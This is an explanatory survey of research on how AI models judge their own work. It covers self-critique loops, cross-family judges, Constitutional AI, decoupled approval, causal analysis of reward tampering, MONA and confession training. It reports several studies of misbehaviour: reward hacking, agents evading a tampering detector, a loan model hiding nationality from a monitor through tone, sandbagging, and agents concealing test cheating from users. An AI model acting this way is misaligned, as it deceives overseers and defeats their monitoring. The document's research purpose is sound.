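In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then rated the level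 of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

IT之家 doesn't mention any comparison with human ratings, and a separate grader is no substitute for one. If the grader works in a fresh conversation, it should avoid the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. But Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, so a misconception about what counts as leading a task could affect both steps.

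Even a small bias would matter, because much of the work was close to the boundary. More than 90% of it was at least collaborative with AI, so at least 64% was collaborative without being led by Claude. If the grader had wrongly promoted one-tenth of the work that was really collaborative, about 7 of the 26 points would come from that error. The grader could also have underrated Claude's role, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers harshly in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

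The increase since February is harder to attribute to bias. If the same grader rated both months, any general leniency would have raised the February figure too. Anthropic could check the level as well as the trend by asking the people who did the work, and a model from another company, to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

### What a judge from another family adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each model judged its own solutions, those of related models and those of other families. The researchers measured how much a judge would help if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer:

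gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are correct, or 73%, which is 13 points above the model's original 60%. If the judge accepted the same 54 correct answers but only 10 wrong ones, the share would rise to 84%, a gain of 24 points over the original.

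Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions by models from other families. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. Gains were larger in maths and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

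The averages probably overstate the benefit of changing families. A strong model that judges other families often judges weaker solvers, which make more errors for it to catch. If a solver is right 90% of the time, the gain cannot exceed 10 points, but if it is right only half the time, the gain can reach 50. The link between similarity and accepted errors is better evidence, because the solver's accuracy does not limit the false-positive rate.

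A judge from another family cannot favour a text for being its own, so it should remove the excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured, which was 20 of the 54 points for Qwen2.5-72B on maths. It may not remove the other 34, because that depends on solving the problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, and models from different companies share many of their errors. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families, self-preference on the writing instructions fell but did not disappear, and the quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families. A weak judge from another company may therefore be worse than a strong one from the policy's own family. A developer can compare judges by measuring each one's false-positive rate on the policy's answers.

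## Self-critique and repeated revision

A developer without a judge from another model family can ask a model to review its own draft. The model criticises and revises the draft repeatedly until it finds nothing left to fix. The decision to stop is then a self-reported value, because it depends on the model's verdict on its own work.

Developers use this loop for three purposes. They can improve a single answer, and a bad critique may then spoil that answer but doesn't change the model. They can train a model on the revised answers, so it learns to imitate whatever the critic accepted. They can also turn the critique into a reward, as in self-rewarding training, which then reinforces whatever the critic overrates.

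### Improving one answer

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, applied the loop to single answers. One model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision, each under a separate prompt. The feedback prompt contains examples of criticism that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, for instance, the feedback recommends the formula N(N + 1)/2. Each revision takes the whole history into account:

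yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, x is the task, the y's are the drafts so far and the f's are the criticisms of them. The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop, or after four rounds.

The gains were large on tasks with many acceptable answers. In comparisons of chat replies, GPT-4's refined version beat its first draft 74.6% of the time. On maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

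Madaan and colleagues attribute the maths result to the critic. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers, although only about 75% of its first answers were correct, a judge–truth gap of about 19 points. Even if ChatGPT approved every correct answer, it must also have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic used the loop to produce training data. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests, but they didn't want to pay people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The critique-and-revision stage had five steps:

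1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The program picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for example by identifying anything unethical or illegal.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the answer to remove the problem.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, picking a principle at random each time, until it has four revisions.
5. The researchers train a new model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

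In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model says that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then revises its answer to advise against it.

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a separate model trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques contributed little in large models, which produced almost equally harmless answers when asked to revise without a critique. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated. The loop also ran for a fixed number of rounds, so stopping did not depend on the model's assessment of whether an answer was good enough. This stage therefore depended much less on accurate self-evaluation than its name suggests. Most of the information probably came from the request to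 remove harmful content, which was usually appropriate because the researchers had chosen prompts that invited such content.

Self-evaluation mattered more in the second stage, which produced a reward. A model chose the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels. With too much training, however, it showed the over-optimisation that Lambert describes. It became overly harsh and added stock reassurances, such as telling users they were valued, to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

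### How Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of how Claude should behave and why. The company uses it at several stages of training. Claude writes conversations where the constitution might apply, responses that follow it, and material that helps later models learn it. Claude also ranks responses, but the announcement gives no figure for how much of the training reward comes from these rankings.

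*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's methods. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote requests for advice from users facing ethical dilemmas, improved them, and drafted replies. It then reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to follow it more closely. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague.

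Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Afterwards the rate was about 1%, but without the final rewriting step it was 19%. This is better evidence for self-revision than a high score from the reviewer would be, because the tests measured behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. It doesn't show that Claude was good at finding faults in its own drafts. The reviewer was given a section of the constitution, while the first draft was written with only a general instruction to follow it, and that extra text may explain much of the gain. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and rewrite in one step.

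They also warn that these methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it. A faulty reward can still teach a model to behave differently from the good examples it was shown.

### Rising scores without any training

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with human ratings over repeated revisions. The researchers took 23 college application essays by human writers and had one model act as both judge and author, under separate prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to apply the same scoring guide. Three people rated each draft, and nobody rated two drafts from the same run.

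GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its drafts, but by less, and the human ratings of its later drafts improved.

Pan and colleagues print one GPT-3.5 run in full. The judge's five sub-scores averaged 5.8 for the original essay, 7.6 for the first revision and 8.6 for the second. The second revision changed some wording near the start and added two sentences about leadership at the end. In the third round the author model returned the essay unchanged, yet the average fell to 8.0, so some of the variation in the scores was noise.

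The researchers also varied whether author and judge saw the same earlier text, showing each role either one or three previous rounds. When GPT-3.5 saw the same rounds in both roles, its scores rose clearly above the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Each arrangement had only 23 essays, so this is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared, but it suggests that whether the two roles see the same text matters more than how much they see.

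The cause of the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings is still unclear. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the scoring guide in the same way, so the author's changes raise only the judge's scores. But if so, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 should have misread the guide too, and its scores were close to the human ratings when it was given one essay at a time. In Zhou's maths experiments, by contrast, a frozen judge also accepted the trained answers. Perhaps the judge in the loop gave credit because it could see the author following its advice, but that would not explain why the gap shrank when the judge was given more of the history than the author was.

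None of this requires a weight update. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the loop changes only the input:

yₜ₊₁ ~ π(y | x, hₜ)

The history hₜ contains the earlier drafts, scores and suggestions. If the judge asks for more reflection, the author adds reflection in the next draft, much as it might after many rounds of training that rewarded reflection. The effect lasts only while the history stays in the model's context, so a new conversation starts without it unless a developer has trained the model on the results.

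Repeated revision can also lead to cheating. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both learned to game tasks by reflecting on earlier attempts, with no further training. An external score does not prevent this if it measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (an earlier version of *SpecBench*, 2026), studied agents that revised code to improve a measured score. On two benchmarks, 73.8% and 46.8% of the optimisations improved that score without improving performance on the real tasks.

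A different group, led by Alexander Pan, studied feedback loops of this kind in 2024. They report that repeated revision made tweets more engaging but also more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score didn't measure, whereas the essay judge was wrong about the quality it was scoring.

### Whether models can correct their own reasoning

Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so the dispute over self-correction has centred on questions with definite answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again. In one condition the model decided whether to change its answer, while in the other a program checked the answer against a key and ended the revision as soon as it was correct.

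| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews, no answer key | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies reported success. The answer key stops the model from changing correct answers, and it also reveals which answers are wrong. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four, then guessed once more if that was also wrong, would correct half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers with the key. GPT-4 would reach 91%, more than it achieved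 by reviewing its answers.

Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, u the share of correct answers that a review spoils, and v the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

This is higher than a only if

v/u > a/(1 − a)

Revision can lower a strong model's accuracy even when its critic is fairly good, because the model has few wrong answers to repair and many correct ones to spoil. If a model is right half the time, revision improves its accuracy when it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils correct ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. Suppose a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of correct ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy then gains 13 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 0.6.

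Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the successes in *Self-Refine*. Madaan and colleagues had asked a model to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, and reported that revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues argue that the feedback prompt contained more informative instructions than the first prompt. When they improved the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision reduced the score to 75.1%.

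Each review also uses more model calls, which could instead produce independent answers. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's maths answers. After nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### What training to check has changed

The 2023 experiments only prompted models to review their work. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to check themselves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models on maths problems. One version earned rewards for correct solutions, and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, as determined by an answer key.

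The table gives their accuracy at judging another model's solutions and their average accuracy at solving competition problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
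| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained to judge solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them, and the largest model trained to judge used only about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in judging. The results clearly support this for the two smaller models, but training the largest model to solve improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did.

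These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. A trained checker can work without an answer key, but it learned to check answers using one, so its verdicts draw on outside information that a prompt alone does not supply.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions when they have no correct answer to consult. The model's developers added a self-checking phase that starts when training progress stalls, and they report that the model then learned faster. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), which tested small models with and without reasoning training, accuracy tended to be lower when self-correction was longer. The literature review in *AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable.

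Asking a model to recheck its reasoning is still a poor way to find errors, but training on checkable problems can make its checks informative. Chen and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, so their results don't show how well the skill transfers to tasks without an answer key.

### When a challenge arrives in conversation

A revision loop presents criticism as the next message in a conversation, which can affect how a model responds. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. They showed one model the other's answer and reasoning as a reply from the user. In a separate test, the same model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. Across eight models, the original answer was correct about half the time.

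The table gives averages over the eight models. In the last row, the user stated what the answer should be without giving reasons.

| How the challenge appeared | Abandoned a correct answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User's reply, bare assertion | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models switched more often in conversation than when they saw the answers side by side. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which switched in 38% of conversations and 46% of side-by-side comparisons. The wording of the challenge mattered as well as the order. Models switched 24% of the time when the challenge gave only an answer but formally asked them to assess it, compared with 85% when it simply asserted the answer.

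Applying the earlier inequality to these rates gives the starting accuracy below which a model would improve if it met such a challenge on every question. This threshold is about 64% for side-by-side comparison, just under 60% for a full rebuttal in conversation, and 55% for a bare assertion. Above it, the model would lose more correct answers than it gained.

The challenges came from other models and appeared as a user's words, so the study does not directly measure how a model responds to its own critique. It does suggest that a mistaken critique can do so much damage partly because the model may accept it based on how it appears in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate their own earlier actions without suggesting that anything was wrong, they found the opposite error, leniency. Together, these results make it risky to treat a model's approval or change of mind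 as evidence about the work.

### When self-critique carries information

A critique is more informative when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it was for the integrals in the experiments by Simonds and colleagues. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), found no successful self-correction from prompting alone except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Maths problems are often no easier to check than to solve, because finding a wrong step can take the same understanding as avoiding it.

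New evidence can make up for a weak critic. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain from *Self-Refine* on maths rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points. Research that *AhaPro* summarises also found that models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is. In programming, an error message can serve the same purpose if the model cannot alter the test that produced it.

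A fresh context can help even when the critic is the same model and has no new evidence. Song cites Tsui's study of 14 models without reasoning training. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared in text presented as someone else's.

Song tested whether Claude reviews its own work better in a new session, using 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Claude reviewed the work either in the session that had produced it or in a new session where it received only the finished work. Song measured performance with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found.

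The new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session. Song first reported that the new session had a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. The new session found no more errors than the single review but raised fewer false alarms, about 3.1 per item compared with 4.2.

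Repeating the review does not reliably help either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a later experiment by Song in which a second round increased false positives (reported errors that aren't real) by 62%. A model that acted on every report would therefore have more chances to spoil correct work.

The case for a fresh context is therefore stronger for grading than for finding faults, because a fresh context avoids the leniency in grading that Khullar and colleagues measured. A new session would also share the model's own misconceptions. Song's test used planted errors, so it did not cover these.

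## Collecting feedback that the judged action cannot change

A fresh conversation removes some of a model's leniency towards its own work, but the output being graded may still influence the judge. The house robot avoided this problem with decoupled feedback, by asking about the shower while it stood in the kitchen. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to single actions, using an agent that takes one action and asks for feedback on another.

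### How decoupled approval works

Approval is a supervisor's rating of an action, including its later consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent only needs to favour actions with high approval now. At each step, the training program

1. samples two actions independently from the current policy,
2. carries out the first,
3. asks the supervisor to rate the second, and
4. updates the policy as if only the second action had been tried.

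Call the first action a and the second k, for "query". The supervisor's true approval of k in situation s is δ(s, k). If carrying out a has tampered with the feedback, the program receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption. The update is the one from the first section, applied to k:

Δθ ∝ (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Uesato and colleagues prove that the corruption has no effect on the average update, provided that c depends on what the agent did and not on what it asked about. The average splits into two parts:

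average of δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The first part is the update that training would make with honest feedback. The second part is a product of two averages because the program samples a and k independently. Its last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, which means any change that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. The second part is therefore zero, however large the corruption is.

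Suppose an agent can take an honest action, which is worth 1, or a tampering action, which is worth 0 but adds 5 to whatever the supervisor reports. The table shows what the program receives.

| Action carried out | Rating when asked about the honest action | Rating when asked about the tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 3.5 | 2.5 |

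In ordinary learning, the agent always gets feedback on the action it has just carried out, so it compares 1 for honesty with 5 for tampering and learns to tamper. In decoupled learning, it compares 3.5 for honesty with 2.5 for tampering and learns to be honest. If the agent tampers with probability q, the average feedback is 1 + 5q for honesty and 5q for tampering, so the difference is 1 for any q.

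The corruption still adds noise. A single rating of 5 for the tampering action makes that action more likely, and only the average over many steps corrects this. The method also doesn't punish tampering. Training makes tampering less likely here because the supervisor sees no value in it. If the supervisor rated both actions equally, the tampering rate would not tend to rise or fall. Uesato and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering.

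### The apple experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The simulation stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes its own feedback. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

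| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from doing so, and decoupled approval matched that rate. A second version, based on Q-learning, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

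Most of the fall from 78% to 6% came before decoupling was added. An agent that optimizes only its next rating gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a block, so the approval agent without decoupling tampered only when a block lay near its route to the apples. It also had better information than the ordinary agent, because its approval ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards. The fall from 18% to 6% is a fairer measure of decoupling's effect, because the two approval agents differed only in whether they used it. Both figures are averages of only two runs, but Uesato and colleagues report that the rates varied by less than 3% between runs.

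The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It lowered the reward when its output indicated possible tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability above 50%. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that had never trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes this agent tampered without triggering the cut-off.

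Like the monitors in the LeetCode experiments, the detector failed because training reinforced whatever tampering it missed. When the researchers added the same detector to the agent with true rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2%. A detector can reduce accidental tampering, but it is much less reliable when the agent gets more reward for evading it.

### When the corruption depends on the question

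The proof requires the corruption to be the same whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. The main exception they name is self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback only when the agent asks about those same actions.

Suppose the tampering action still adds 5, but only to its own ratings. The honest action always gets 1. The tampering action gets 5 if the agent has just tampered, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 5q. Tampering therefore looks better whenever q is above 0.2. An agent that starts by tampering half the time will learn to always tamper, while one that starts at 10% will tend to stop. This fits a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues, which they did not prove, that the guarantee might survive if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough at every step.

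Persuasive text is worse because it takes effect as soon as the judge reads it, and the judge has to read an answer to rate it. If a wrong answer is worth 0 but its wording adds 5 to its rating, the judge gives it 5 even if the model never sends it to anyone. Sampling a second action doesn't help, and the wrong answer wins at any starting probability.

A chat assistant could face both kinds of corruption. Flattery that puts a user in a good mood may raise their rating of any reply, and decoupling cancels this effect. A reply that convinces the user of its own false conclusion raises only its own rating, so decoupling doesn't help. Commit-first judging targets this second case.

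Decoupling is also hard to use when a computer grades a program by running it. In the LeetCode environment, the response contained the code that replaced the tests, so the grader could not run the response without carrying out the action being judged.

Even where the assumption holds, the supervisor has to rate actions whose results nobody will see, and the theory assumes those ratings are accurate. The apple agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise.

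### Tracing the paths to the reward

Decoupled approval blocks one path from an action to its own rating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and colleagues, uses causal influence diagrams to look for all such paths. Each diagram has a node for every decision, reward and other relevant quantity, and arrows show which nodes can affect which others. An agent can have an incentive to change something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

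The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the world, along the path action → state of the world → reward. Tampering uses other paths:

- **Reward function:** action → reward function → reward. The agent rewrites the program that calculates its reward.
- **Feedback:** action → user's feedback → reward function → reward. The agent influences the people or data that train the reward function.
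- **Inputs:** action → sensor → reward, as with the car's faulty GPS receiver.

However capable the agent is, it can have an incentive of that kind only if the path is present. The path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow only shows that one thing can affect another. The conclusions also depend on whether the designers have drawn every arrow that exists.

### Planning by the current reward function

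One way to remove the first two paths is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores each outcome with the reward function it has now. If Θₜ is the reward function at time t and Sₜ is the state of the world, an ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, while the modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Rewriting the function no longer raises the score, because the agent doesn't use the new function to score the plan.

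Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The agent can walk past the user, who corrects the function, or step on special tiles that change it. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond.

An ordinary agent sets both values to +1, collects everything and receives 3. Under the current function, the same outcome scores 2 − 1 = 1, while collecting only the rocks scores 2. An agent that plans by the current function therefore has no reason to use the tiles.

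An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may still avoid the user. After a correction, it would collect the diamond and leave the rocks, an outcome the current function scores at −1. If the agent anticipates this, it walks around the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present goal would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the direct route, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. This second agent accepts both useful and accidental changes to its reward function, which the first agent guards against.

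Input tampering needs a different remedy, because the car's reward function never changes. Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw sensor readings. A car that could still predict what it would see through the windscreen would believe it had not arrived, whatever the GPS receiver showed. The designers would have to interpret those beliefs, which is difficult in a large neural network.

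These designs are hard to apply to language model training, which doesn't predict futures and score them with a fixed function. The analysis also doesn't cover cases where a persuasive wrong answer fools a judge whose program and inputs haven't been tampered with, because Everitt and colleagues treat a badly specified reward as a separate problem.

### MONA: rewarding each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies part of this approach to language models. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be later. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier ones.

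MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early step sets up a trick that raises the reward for a later one. Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. An overseer gives 0.9 to both thorough tests and trivial ones, because all of them are correct. The code then earns 0.4 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total reward, which is 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the overseer's 0.9 in both cases, so training doesn't favor trivial tests, even if the overseer fails to notice that they are trivial.

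Farquhar and colleagues tried this programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, some with the same expected output every time. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but code that did better on the hidden tests.

In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised it. It had learned to describe identical finances more negatively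 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced its score. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect, and the model scored about as well as possible without using it.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that stores the expected test outputs. By their causal analysis, the model still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its current step is good. A model trained with MONA also misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, so they don't recommend MONA for present systems.

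The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the copy's success determined the approval for the rewritten text. The model being trained learned again to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Separating the rewriting from the decision was not enough, because the reward still depended on an outcome that the trick influenced.

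*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines approval that comes from a trained classifier. The task is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score by pushing in two.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best classifier | 0% | 11.9% |

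The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The third comes from Heath's own run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Confessions: rewarding a separate report for honesty

MONA changes the policy's incentives. Another approach keeps the reward for the work unchanged and asks the policy for an honest report afterwards.

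Models without special training leave a lot out of their reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents from five models cheated on a test. In 97% of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the written specification, but only 55% of the reports to the user disclosed this even partly. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) says that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data.

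OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for improving such reports. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession with three parts:

1. a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have satisfied,
2. an assessment of whether it satisfied each one, and
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty and completeness. That grade never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission. Only an accurate self-report earns this second reward, whereas accurate self-reports earned nothing in the earlier experiment with ignored grades.

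OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. OpenAI found that the model missed most of these confessions because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

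*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it gave them to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

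The two rewards are separate, but they train the same parameters, so learning to confess could change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the model does its main work, so training the adapter cannot affect that work.

### Who grades the confession

The confession judge usually has no answer key. If it did, the training program could penalise the bad answer directly. A confession is therefore a self-reported value too, and a model could learn to write false confessions that the judge accepts.

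Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and f the chance that it accepts a false claim of good behaviour. Honesty pays better when

v > f

Training can favour honest confessions even if the judge that grades them is easy to fool, as long as it accepts honest confessions more often than lies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking its grader, so training favours the trick. If the confession judge would accept a lie half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average whenever the judge accepts the truth more than half the time. This is plausible because the model can point to the line of code that cheats, and checking one line is easier than searching the whole program.

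OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The confessions still improved until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Once a confession identified the sentence with the wrong word count, even a weak judge could confirm the error.

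The inequality can also go the other way. Suppose a model has manipulated a complicated measurement. The judge would accept a report that mentions no problems 98% of the time, because it rarely detects such manipulation itself, but would accept an honest explanation only 90% of the time, because it sometimes misunderstands the explanation. Training would then favour silence, or a confession to a minor fault. The word-count experiment doesn't test this case, because word counts are easy to check.

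Barak and colleagues also note that a confession covers only the questions in its format, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's ordinary reasoning can sometimes reveal such a problem, and in many of their tests a monitor did better with that reasoning than with the confession. However, those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not what confessions are for. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if written reasoning becomes less informative.

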